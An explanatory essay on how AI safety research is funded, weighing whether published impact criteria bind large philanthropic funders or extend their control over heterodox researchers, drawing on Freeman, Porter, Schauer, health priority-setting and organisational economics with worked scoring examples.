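# Do written impact criteria constrain or empower the funders of AI safety research?

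## How AI safety research is funded and what the dispute is about

AI safety research is work on preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. AI companies fund some of it in their own laboratories, and governments fund some as well. Independent researchers and nonprofit groups depend heavily on grants from a small number of philanthropic funders. These funders commonly ask applicants to explain how a project would reduce risk, and some publish the criteria they use to judge the answers. People in the field disagree about whether such criteria restrain the funders or give them more control over what everyone else studies.

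### The funders and their budgets

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is by far the largest funder of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and drawing them into the subject) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that researches alignment, or how to get AI systems to do what people intend.

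The funding platform Manifund keeps a running digest of the field's funders. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), in its version of 1 November, has these estimates for six of them:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Ways to apply in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Calls for field-building, events and new organisations; it finds most grantees itself |
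| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | None |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Occasional calls, none open |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | General application |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Occasional calls, none open |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | General application |

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, is the newest of the six. In June 2026, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. That money also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so research on the safety of AI models will probably get much less than the $250 million in the table.

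Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and relies on part-time evaluators whom it calls recommenders. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, concentrates on academic research. The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller than these but mattered a good deal to newcomers. EA Funds, which housed it, counts more than 820 grants by the fund since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, and many were the first funding a person or project received. The fund closed in August 2026, and its successor started with about $1 million.

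Public money comes from government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a pool of £27 million, to which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several foundations also contribute. The first round received more than 800 applications, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

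All these totals depend on which grants are counted and when. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for 2025 and Manifund reports $409 million, but neither is necessarily wrong, because they cover different scopes. Manifund added up two public grant lists, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks ($85.0 million). The lists also change over time. The second shrank by $12 million over two weeks in September 2026, apparently because Coefficient Giving re-dated or reclassified some grants. The lists also omit some funding, including the $160 million for Resolution.

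Other funders' totals are also hard to interpret. JuanGarcia (2025), in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, counted only about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34.33 million as money for AI. Longview and its staff have at different times reported "over $50 million", "over $60 million" and "over $75 million" for 2025, the last covering all its causes. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving, for instance, granted $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. Totals also depend on whether they count money approved or money paid. By September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million.

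### What concentration means for a rejected applicant

These discrepancies are too small to change which funder supplies most of the money. Manifund's 2025 figures total about $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving supplied 72 percent, or 69 percent if its own lower figure is used. The 2026 estimates total about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient Giving's share falls to 54 percent as the OpenAI Foundation, Longview and some newer foundations grow.

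That fall probably overstates how far the field has diversified. In 2026 Moskovitz became the second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and is supplying $29 million of the $63 million in its main round. He also funded the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform through which several donors fund projects together. Coefficient Giving's influence also extends beyond its own grants. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writes that its staff advise dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give.

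A researcher turned down by Coefficient Giving can apply elsewhere, but Muehlhauser, who leads some of its AI grantmaking, says that money from other sources is scarcer. Much of that other money is also not open to unsolicited proposals. According to Manifund's digest, the funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8 percent of the total. Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls so that its staff could spend more time deciding which organisations ought to exist and recruiting founders for them. EA Funds objects that this approach suits ideas "already on someone's radar" and misses projects that nobody thought to request.

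An applicant learns little from a refusal. Coefficient Giving expects to keep declining many proposals, "even good ones", in favour of its most important bets. Muehlhauser lists several reasons why an organisation that his colleagues rate well may still lack money. For example, its next project may fall just below the bar, or nobody may have had time to review it. Outsiders cannot distinguish these reasons from a judgement that the research is misguided.

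AI safety funding also depends on the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends on AI. If so, a fall in AI valuations would hurt most of the funders at once, and a researcher could lose her second and third funding options along with her first.

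### The terms of the dispute

Written impact criteria are published statements of what a funder looks for in a project's expected effect on the world. They may include weights and scores. For example, Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which took donations from anybody, required grantees to have a "legible theory of change", meaning a public case for their impact that would appeal to a wide range of donors.

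A theory of impact, which funders call a "theory of change" or "path to impact", is an account of the steps by which a project would reduce risk from AI. For example, in one project from the UK institute's first round, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a method for training AI models whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If the method works at a useful scale, developers could better predict what a training run will produce, which may let them steer training toward models that behave as intended. A reviewer might accept that the method would improve prediction but doubt that it would help developers steer training.

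Heterodox research is work on an agenda, or from assumptions, that the main funders and laboratories do not currently favour. A plausible example is the work of PIBBSS, a group that brings ideas about intelligence in biological and social systems to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks each grant down by panel of recommenders. The fund's main panel recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, while a panel with a special interest in freedom recommended $1,002,000. Part of that gap may come from the fund's method, which is based on the value of each additional dollar, so one panel has less reason to give once another has given. Still, researchers whose work divides evaluators this way have good reason to care who reads their applications.

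Trusted-adviser funding is grantmaking that relies on the private judgement of chosen people, on references and on personal reputation. The Long-Term Future Fund was a fairly pure case. Its outgoing lead explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the managers shut the fund, rather than hand its name to a new team, because its record mostly reflected "particular people's judgement". Giving What We Can, which assesses funds for donors, applies the same reasoning in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) and will not carry its evaluation of the old fund over to the successor. The larger funds also work partly this way. A job notice in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* describes software that helps philanthropists delegate their deliberation "to trusted advisors", and Lightcone Commons invites its funders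 to "defer to grant evaluators".

A funder can take open applications and still rely on trusted advisers. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted proposals from anyone, without an introduction, and its managers then used their own judgement to assess them. One organisation can also use both written criteria and private judgement. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which has a published test, took in $1.5 million in 2025, about 3 percent of the lowest figure Longview gives for the money it directed that year. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* page describes the Frontier AI Fund as "private" and "discretionary", and offers its report to prospective donors of more than $100,000. Longview says that keeping such reports private lets it support riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects. The public fund is now closing, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*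 (2026).

A decision is contestable if an outsider can show that it conflicts with a public standard, and can show this to someone with the authority to change it. For example, the published rules of Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders of new safety organisations, include an automatic filter against submissions that appear to be AI-generated. If the filter rejected an applicant who had written every word herself, she could contest the decision by sending her drafts to a staff member with the authority to reinstate her submission. Without such a person, she could not contest it, even with her drafts. She also could not contest a rejection on the grounds that her project fell below the bar, because she would have no way to show that it conflicted with a public standard.

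### The charge and the counter-case

Critics say that impact criteria favour established agendas and add to funders' power. A theory of impact is convincing only to readers who accept certain premises about where the danger lies and what sort of research can address it. Researchers on established agendas can take those premises for granted, but those who reject them must defend both their own premises and their project in the same few pages, to a grantmaker with little time. Funding therefore shifts toward work that funders already understand. Whoever writes the criteria also decides what counts as impact. Applicants change their plans to fit, and funders can present a rejection based on taste as the result of an impartial standard.

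Defenders of written criteria reply that funders already have this power. A foundation that supplies more than half of a field's money will shape what the field studies whether or not it writes its criteria down. If it relies on advisers, references and reputation, its preferences still affect who gets funded, but applicants cannot easily learn what those preferences are, whom the funder consulted or what they said. Applicants with friends among the grantmakers can find out informally, so on this argument a published standard most helps someone with an unusual idea and no connections. She can see what she has to show, compare her refusal with the grants the funder did make, and hold the funder to its stated criteria.

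### Three separate questions

This dispute mixes three questions: whether criteria bind the funder, whether they help unorthodox applicants, and whether they improve the choice of grants. The answers can differ. A foundation might follow its criteria exactly even though they rule out every unusual agenda. Criteria might help more unorthodox applicants win funding but make the grants worse, for example if reviewers began to reward skill at filling in forms. A private checklist could improve a grantmaker's judgement without binding anyone, because no one else would see it.

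Whether written criteria constrain a funder depends on how it behaves. Its published documents are good evidence of what it has promised and how much discretion (freedom to decide without a stated rule) it has kept, but not of whether it keeps its promises. The useful evidence on that comes from cases where someone challenged a decision and the funder had to answer.

Comparing how similar applicants fare under written criteria and under private judgement would show whether written criteria help heterodox applicants. Records of grant decisions in the established sciences come closest to this, since they cover many applicants and reviewers, but heterodox work may be received differently in medicine or physics than in AI safety. Recommenders and grantmakers have also written accounts of how they chose. These accounts are much more directly relevant, but they come from people whom funders already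 trusted, and rejected applicants have a different view of the process.

Experiments give the most direct evidence on whether criteria improve funding choices, because a researcher can ask some evaluators to state their criteria, let others judge without doing so, and compare the results. Science-funding records also help when they compare reviewers' scores with what the projects later achieved. It is hard to decide which choice was better, however, because AI safety grants aim to prevent catastrophes and nobody can count the catastrophes that a given grant prevented. Studies therefore use substitutes such as citations or the agreement of other experts. Most of these studies concern other sciences, and the closest concern grants for AI policy.

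## Whether written criteria make a funder's power visible and open to challenge

One influential argument that written rules protect outsiders comes from the American women's liberation movement, where many groups in the early 1970s deliberately did without leaders or formal procedures. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Freeman (1972) argued that these groups had leaders anyway, and that most members had no say in choosing them and no way to hold them to account.

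### Power without written rules

Freeman argues that any lasting group develops a structure, because its members differ in talent and background. A group can therefore choose only whether to have a formal structure as well as the informal one. Without a formal structure, the people who decide are usually a set of friends. They don't need to conspire, because they share values, talk between meetings and consult each other about decisions. As a result, they have often begun to form a view before anyone else hears of the question. Joining them takes the right background and manner and a lot of spare time. Freeman points out that these have little to do with competence, and that a woman with a full-time job rarely has time to cultivate the necessary friendships.

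Grantmaking through references and reputation has some of the same features. Someone working alone in another country may have to guess from two or three rejections whether grantmakers have lost interest in her agenda, and may guess wrong. Freeman thought the people with the most influence usually defended informality most strongly, whether or not they recognised their own power. That is hard to verify for any particular grantmaker, who may favour informality because she has knowledge she cannot easily put into words.

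Freeman argues that writing down how a group decides makes it harder for an informal network to control everything and gives other members a way to attack that network, though it does not usually break the network up. She cites earlier women's movements, which tried to get organisations to formalise how they selected people. Men continued to discriminate through private networks afterwards, but it was more difficult. If grantmaking works similarly, published criteria should make friendship with a grantmaker less valuable but not worthless.

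However, most of Freeman's remedies depend on members of a movement being able, in principle, to choose and remove whoever holds authority. A foundation that publishes its criteria follows her advice to spread information widely, but donors, not applicants, still appoint and dismiss its grantmakers.

Some of Freeman's contemporaries also thought her remedy was worse than the problem. Levine (1974) replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny*, and a 1984 preface to *The tyranny of structurelessness* describes Levine as fearing a return to the stifling bureaucracy of earlier movements. There is also evidence that informal relations can help keep officials accountable. Bernstein and Rodríguez, in *The Accountable Bureaucrat*, interviewed officials at numerous American agencies and concluded that everyday practices and working relationships support a kind of accountability that elections and courts alone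 cannot provide. But those officials work under statutes and outside oversight that private grantmakers mostly lack, so this is weak evidence that a foundation's informal practices would make it accountable.

Freeman conceded that informal groups sometimes work very well. Those groups have a narrow task and a few similar members who talk constantly and can fill in for one another. A small grantmaking team could easily fit that description. Its members' similarity should worry an applicant with unorthodox views, because people who share most of their assumptions can work quickly together without having to defend them.

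### When experts accept rules

One reason people with power might write rules down, even if informality suits them, is that outsiders don't trust their judgement. Theodore Porter, a historian of science, gave this explanation in his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*, a study of accountants, actuaries and state engineers who had increasingly come to justify their decisions with uniform calculations. Many of them would have preferred to use their judgement. In an interview, Florin and Porter's *The Greatest Number*, he explains that they felt they had no choice, because sceptical outsiders were criticising them and they lacked the standing to ask for trust. An engineer who wanted to build a canal had to produce a cost-benefit figure that any other engineer would also have reached.

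On this account, professions adopt rules out of weakness. Porter says in the interview that there is "power in having the authority to deviate from the rules", an authority that doctors had until recently and accountants often lacked. Porter (1996), in *Culture of Objectivity*, adds that unwritten knowledge works best within tight-knit groups, while explicit, impersonal reasoning suits audiences far outside them. This doesn't imply that the rules improved decisions. *Book review trust in numbers* (2024), on the blog Surfing Complexity, interprets the book as showing that rigour spread because the public distrusted certain professions, not because it produced better results.

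Longview fits Porter's pattern quite well, since it attached its published test to the fund open to any donor. But the outsiders it had to satisfy were donors. Criteria that a funder writes to reassure donors may help applicants only incidentally, for example by making clear what they should explain.

Porter's history is also weaker evidence than it first appears that criteria will restrain the biggest funders. The accountants and engineers he describes could not drop a rule when it became inconvenient, because their critics would have noticed and could have hurt them. A foundation that spends one family's money faces little such pressure. It may publish criteria out of conviction or to save applicants time, and it can withdraw them for equally good reasons.

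Porter gives heterodox researchers a reason to prefer rules. He imagines a welfare office where a few officials hand out benefits according to their own sense of who needs them. Even without ill will or self-dealing, the officials may respond mostly to suffering among people close to them. Porter thinks such a system is especially bad for people whom others see as different. He still wants some professional discretion to temper the rules.

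### How giving a reason creates a commitment

A funder that nobody can compel might still restrict its later choices by explaining its decisions. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made the general argument in a 1995 article, *Giving Reasons*, and restated it in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), where he says that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he carries one whenever rain is forecast. If he says that he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa, a friend can reasonably ask him to support another charity that does the same.

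Suppose a foundation rejects an interpretability project (a study of what happens inside an AI model) because no AI company has agreed to use the results. Giving that reason commits the foundation to treating other projects without such an agreement the same way. If it funds one the next month, the first applicant can ask what the difference was. The foundation may have a good answer, since Schauer treats the commitment as presumptive, and his Oxfam donor can escape it by finding a relevant difference or by having run out of money. But the applicant, who first had to show that her project deserved funding, can now expect the foundation to show why its reason for rejecting her didn't apply to the project it funded.

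Schauer acknowledges that whoever gives a broad reason gives up freedom in future cases whose details nobody can foresee, so a careful decider may prefer narrow reasons or none. Sherwin notes that modern judges openly create law for later cases while explaining their decision in the current one. A single vivid case can then produce a rule that suits later cases badly. A funder that had just lost money on a project with no clear milestones might demand milestones from everyone, including theorists who cannot honestly supply them.

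Giving reasons also takes time. The US Supreme Court declines thousands of cases a year without explanation, and Schauer thinks it could hardly do otherwise. Grant programmes with hundreds of applicants face the same problem on a smaller scale. Publishing criteria in advance instead of explaining each decision saves time, since the funder writes one explanation for everybody, but an applicant who reads only the general standard cannot tell which part she failed.

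How much a standard constrains a funder also depends on its wording. Schauer contrasts rules that are precise in most applications, such as a ban on vehicles in a park, with rules that are vague in nearly all of them. American custody law often requires judges to serve "the best interests of the child", which leaves them to their own judgement in almost every contested case. A limit of $100,000 per grant resembles the vehicle ban, while "a convincing theory of impact" is much closer to the custody standard. Funders usually decide heterodox applications on the vague criterion, which puts those applicants at a disadvantage.

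Evidence from courts is mixed on whether stated reasons restrain people. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, ran four pre-registered experiments on cases where the legal rule conflicted with fairness. Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial decision making*, which summarises research on this conflict, reports that judges who write out their reasons keep closer to the formal rule. Earlier decisions seem to have less reliable effects. In an experiment reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide a realistic appeal, and some received a weak precedent. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than legally irrelevant facts about the defendant.

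Top courts are the courts most like a large foundation, because no higher body reviews their decisions. Schauer's example of a broken commitment is *Shelley v. Kraemer*, a 1948 case about property deeds that barred buyers by race. The Supreme Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes state action when courts enforce it, but later declined to apply that reasoning to wills and trespass. Krotoszynski (2022), in *On the Importance of Being Earnest*, finds that American judges reliably follow the rule against censoring the press before publication, but follow their stated rules about respecting constitutional precedent much less often. Schauer has argued that precedent has little influence on the Supreme Court, though Edmundson (2008), in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, disputes this. Grantmakers have no comparable professional duty to be consistent, so their published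 reasons probably bind them less than judges' reasons bind judges.

### What an applicant needs to contest a decision

Health systems have faced a similar problem for decades, because they cannot pay for every treatment and people disagree about which patients should come first. In a 1997 article on health insurers, Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed an approach called "accountability for reasonableness". Its central premise, according to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, is that people find it easier to agree on a fair process than on principles for a fair result. The approach therefore suits AI safety, where researchers disagree about what the main danger is.

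The approach has four conditions, which *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* sets out in a study of a Ugandan hospital. Published impact criteria meet them only in part:

| Condition | What it requires | What published criteria supply on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone can see the decisions and the reasons for them | The general standard, without its application to any proposal |
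| Relevance | Fair-minded people can agree that the reasons bear on the choice | A text whose relevance outsiders can dispute |
| Appeals | People can challenge a decision, and the decider can revise it | Something to cite, but nobody to hear the case |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or public regulation makes sure the other conditions hold | Nothing, beyond possible embarrassment |

Publication therefore meets roughly half of one condition and makes another easier to argue about, which is still useful. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* examined a Canadian programme for managing hospital waiting times. Most of its expert panels used similar reasons, including scientific evidence, but nobody had tried to state those reasons or apply them consistently, so outsiders could not tell whether the experts weighed things as the public would. A foundation whose grantmakers agree on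 sensible criteria but do not publish them leaves its applicants in the same position.

The missing conditions matter more when the funder and the applicant disagree. A foundation could voluntarily arrange enforcement by appointing an outside reviewer and agreeing to publish the findings. It is less clear how much transparency helps without penalties. GPSA's *Social Accountability and the Effectiveness of Sanctions* (2022) covers both the widespread belief among people who study public services that transparency achieves less without sanctions and the question of how much evidence supports it.

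The health case is an imperfect guide to philanthropy because patients often have some entitlement to care, while no researcher is entitled to a donor's money. A right of appeal is therefore easier to justify against an insurer than against a philanthropist. The framework also aims at legitimacy, meaning that the right people decided in an acceptable way. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* distinguishes legitimacy from correctness, giving the example of someone who accepts a "not guilty" verdict from a fair trial while believing that the defendant did it. Similarly, a funder could meet all four conditions and still reject the research that would have mattered most.

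### Two proposals and one weight

A small calculation makes it easier to see what publication changes. Suppose a funder scores proposals from 0 to 5 on path to impact, rigour and neglectedness (how little attention others give the problem). Path to impact carries a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the other two criteria share the remaining 1 − *w*. A heterodox proposal scores 2 on path to impact and 5 on each of the others. A mainstream proposal scores 5 on path to impact and 3 on each of the others. Their totals are:

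- Heterodox: 2*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 − 3*w*
- Mainstream: 5*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 2*w*

The totals are equal when 5 − 3*w* = 3 + 2*w*, or *w* = 0.4. The heterodox proposal ranks first only if the weight is below 0.4.

| Weight on path to impact | Heterodox total | Mainstream total | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 | Heterodox |
| 0.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 4.2 | Mainstream |

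If the funder never publishes *w*, it can defend either ranking afterwards. It can tell the heterodox applicant that path to impact matters a great deal, and tell the mainstream applicant in another round that rigour comes first. Neither applicant could show that anything was wrong. This can happen without dishonesty, because a grantmaker who has never fixed a weight may sincerely remember using whichever one fits her conclusion.

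Now suppose the funder publishes a weight of 0.3 before the round. It can still fund the mainstream proposal first, but it would have to state and explain the exception to its own standard. If the published weight is 0.6, the heterodox proposal loses, and everyone can see why. Its author can challenge the rule, though not how the funder applied it, by arguing that a field this uncertain about the sources of danger shouldn't give 60 percent of the marks to one criterion.

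In the same example, publishing the weight achieves little if the scores stay private. At *w* = 0.3 the heterodox proposal leads the mainstream one by 4.1 to 3.6. If a reviewer marks it down from 5 to 4 on both rigour and neglectedness, its total falls to 3.4 and it loses. The funder doesn't need to make an exception to reject it, and the applicant never learns that the scores were close. To contest the decision, she would need to see her scores, the reviewer's reasons and some description of what separates a 4 from a 5.

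### Who really decides

A reviewer with that much freedom has what economists call real authority. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish it from formal authority, which is the right to decide. In their model, a superior has the formal right to choose a project and a subordinate investigates the options. The superior learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his recommendation because she might do worse by choosing blindly. He therefore has effective control with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

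Suppose a donor can overrule a grantmaker on any grant but almost never has grounds to, because the donor properly examines only one grant in ten. The grantmaker reaches an informed view on eight in ten. The donor then makes 10 percent of the decisions and the grantmaker makes 72 percent (0.9 × 0.8). In the other 18 percent, neither knows enough to fund anything.

Written criteria change the formal part of this arrangement, but control stays with whoever knows whether a proposal deserves a 2 or a 4. That holds even if a board might adopt a weight of 0.3 and promise that staff will follow it. An appeals officer would have the same problem as the donor, since she will tend to approve the original score unless she studies the proposal. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both make this more likely. Both are likely in AI safety, where budgets are growing fast and, according to Muehlhauser,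 grantmakers are scarce.

Closer supervision would help with this, but in the model the subordinate investigates less when his superior is more likely to overrule him. If the burden of his effort rises with its square, his effort falls in proportion to 1 − *E*. Suppose the donor now examines half the grants. The grantmaker's chance of reaching an informed view drops from 80 percent to about 44 percent, and the share of cases in which nobody knows enough rises from 18 to 28 percent. The donor gains control, but the foundation finds fewer good projects. It might well miss the unusual ones, since they take the most work to understand.

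A funder can also take back any authority it has given away. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority In Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top and any delegation is informal. A foundation's promise to follow a published weight has the same weakness, because no applicant can make a court enforce it. The funder's concern for its reputation may partly make up for this. Aghion and Tirole note that a superior who deals with many subordinates can benefit from a reputation for intervening only when it matters. A funder that wants good proposals in the future has a similar reason to keep its promises, but only if applicants can tell when it breaks them.

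### How criteria can extend a funder's power

Critics also worry that written criteria give too much power to whoever chooses them, because that choice determines what the field will work on. Porter describes how scientists in the late nineteenth century argued fiercely over the standard unit of electrical resistance, and the British more or less won. The result gave British manufacturers an advantage, but British scientists did not describe it as a victory for their own local standard. A criterion such as "likely to influence frontier AI companies" can also look neutral to people who already think the danger lies with those companies. The historian John Handel reads the whole of Porter's *Trust in Numbers* as an account of how experts used numbers to assert power over the public.

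Defenders can reply that, among applications that reach a reviewer, an unwritten preference for the same projects would exclude the same people. But publishing the criteria also affects work that nobody has proposed yet. *Governing by Numbers* (Miller, 2001) describes how this happens inside companies. Instead of telling managers which investments to make, head office can set a percentage return for all investments and leave managers "free" to choose, and they will start to regulate themselves.

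The two proposals illustrate the size of this pressure. Suppose the heterodox researcher could redesign her project to score 4 on every criterion by adding a more familiar application and dropping some of the difficult theory. She would gain two points on path to impact and lose one on each of the other criteria, so her total would change by 2*w* − (1 − *w*), or 3*w* − 1. The redesign therefore raises her score whenever the weight is above one third. With a published weight of 0.6, her score rises from 3.2 to 4.0, which gives her a strong reason to make the project more conventional. At 0.3, it falls slightly. A funder cannot tell from the score which of these changes improve the research and which improve only the application.

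Applicants already try to guess what funders want, and well-connected ones guess better. Publishing the criteria probably makes applicants adapt more overall, but it gives them all the same information. Whether an unorthodox researcher benefits depends on the criteria. She would be better off with a published weight of 0.3 than with rumours, but might prefer rumours to a published weight of 0.6 if there was some chance that a sympathetic grantmaker would ignore it. The effect on the field grows with the funder's share of its money. A foundation that supplied 5 percent could set eccentric criteria without changing many people's plans.

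Adaptation can also make applicants less candid. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his superior's does better by withholding information, because a well-informed superior would overrule him. An applicant is not quite a subordinate, but a researcher who doubts the premises behind a funder's criteria has a similar motive to leave those doubts out of the application. The funder then overestimates how much the field agrees with it.

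Written criteria can also help a funder deflect blame for its choices. Schauer reports a near-consensus among lawyers that judicial opinions often present a choice as if earlier law had compelled it. A foundation could likewise tell the heterodox applicant that she lost by 4.2 to 3.2, as though the decision were a matter of arithmetic, when someone at the foundation had chosen the 0.6 weight. But the funder must mention the weight to use this excuse, and the applicant then knows exactly what to dispute. A funder that cites only "fit" or "the bar" deflects blame at least as well and gives her nothing to argue with. Still, a score may discourage applicants who would have argued with a person, and no economist or lawyer cited here has measured how often that happens.

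Greater scrutiny could also make grantmakers choose worse projects. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2023) analyses cases where a poorly informed public rewards an official for bad actions and punishes good ones, which gives the official a reason to do what looks right. A grantmaker who expects outsiders to compare her decisions with a published standard may prefer a project whose path to impact is easy to explain, even if she thinks a stranger one is better. This is a serious problem for the defenders' case, because it most harms the researchers they want to help. A funder could reduce the problem by having specialists hear appeals and consider only whether the decision followed the standard. However, specialists from the dominant agendas may bring back the bias that the heterodox applicant was trying to escape.

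Part of the agenda-setting problem comes from when outsiders get to speak. Ponomarenko and Friedman, in *Democratic Accountability and Policing*, point out that most American government bodies make their rules public before they act, and many invite comment first. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, asks for views before it announces new emission standards. *Who decides who goes first?* argues that in healthcare, the choice of who sets the criteria can itself affect how fair a process is. A foundation could publish a draft weight of 0.6 a few months before a round, and the heterodox researcher could argue for 0.3 before anyone had scored her proposal. The foundation would still choose the weight, and the people it most needed to hear from might not know it had asked for comment.

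## Whether written criteria can capture what a good grantmaker knows

Grantmakers often can't write down what tells them that a project will go well, so a funder could consult everyone about the weights of its criteria and still choose badly. A grantmaker who has argued with a researcher for two years may know that she drops her own ideas quickly when they fail, which matters a lot in exploratory work. The researcher can't show this on a form, since any applicant could claim it. This is the main argument for leaving grantmakers with discretion.

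### Knowledge that nobody else can check

Economists call this kind of knowledge "soft" information. Jeremy Stein (2000), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, defines it as information that only the person who produced it can directly verify. His example is a loan officer who has come to believe that the president of a small company is honest, prudent and hardworking. The officer can say so in a report, but his superiors can't tell from it whether he is right. "Hard" information is the kind they can verify, such as the income on a mortgage applicant's tax returns.

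In Aghion and Tirole's model, closer supervision makes a subordinate investigate less. Stein argues that this depends on the kind of information. A loan officer who can't prove what he knows will study local businesses less if head office may move his budget to another city. If he can prove it, he may study them harder, because good evidence can win him a larger budget.

Stein's model also applies to grants. Suppose two grantmakers each have $2 million and two proposals, and every proposal is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong project produces 10 units of value with $1 million and 18 with $2 million. A weak one produces 4 with $1 million and less than 8 with $2 million.

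| Who can tell strong proposals from weak ones | Expected total value |
|---|---|
| Nobody, so each project gets $1 million | 28 |
| Each grantmaker, for her own two proposals | 32 |
| One person, for all four, who can move money between grantmakers | 33 |

Half the time, a grantmaker has one strong and one weak proposal. If she knows which is which, she gives the strong one her whole budget and gets 18 units instead of 14. Central control adds only one more unit, and only if the person in charge knows as much as both grantmakers together. If the funder insists on evidence that head office can verify, and none exists, its total falls back to 28 units.

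Some evidence suggests that real organisations behave this way. *Incomplete Contracts and the Role of Small Firms* (Stein, 2015) cites a study by Liberti and Mian of a single bank, where officials relied less on credit officers' subjective assessments when an application had to go further up for approval. It also cites research which found that small banks rely more on personal contact than large ones and seem to be better at easing their borrowers' shortage of credit.

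But a bank learns within a few years whether a borrower repaid, and can stop trusting an officer whose hunches fail. AI safety funders rarely find out so clearly whether a grant worked. Stein's managers also want the most productive projects their budget allows, whereas critics of discretion worry that grantmakers want something slightly different, such as projects that resemble their own past research.

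Large AI safety funders already make their staff put soft information into writing. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) describes two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, where he investigated proposals and wrote up recommendations for senior colleagues. He says a big part of the job is to "translate" good opportunities for people who have no time to investigate them. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, therefore already does much of the work of writing down its reasons, at least for the grants it makes. It could still reasonably object to showing those reasons to outsiders, or to fixing the criteria before it has seen the proposals.

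### Backing ideas that score badly

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for discretion in "Hits-based Giving", a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He suspected that a few enormous successes account for most of what philanthropy achieves. In his example, a $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths is worth the same as one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to support work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail.

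The essay argues against several rules that would exclude such bets, including requiring strong evidence and deferring to experts. It also says the organisation does not expect to fully justify its grants in writing. Karnofsky feared that staff would think ahead to the public write-up and avoid grants whose case was complex or hard to summarise. To prevent this, staff first recommended grants internally, and other employees prepared the public version after decision-makers had approved the basic idea. He also wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, because a compromise among many people is usually defensible but seldom extraordinary.

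Scoring systems can have the fault that Karnofsky describes. Suppose a rubric gives up to 5 points for the likelihood of success and up to 5 for the size of the benefit. A conventional project has an 80 percent chance of producing 10 units of value, so its expected value is 8. A strange one has a 5 percent chance of producing 400, so its expected value is 20. Reviewers might reasonably give the conventional project 4 points for likelihood and 3 for benefit, and the strange one 1 and 5, so the conventional project would win by 7 to 6. Because the scale stops at 5, they can't record that the strange project's benefit would be 40 times as large, whereas a grantmaker with discretion can take that into account and fund it.

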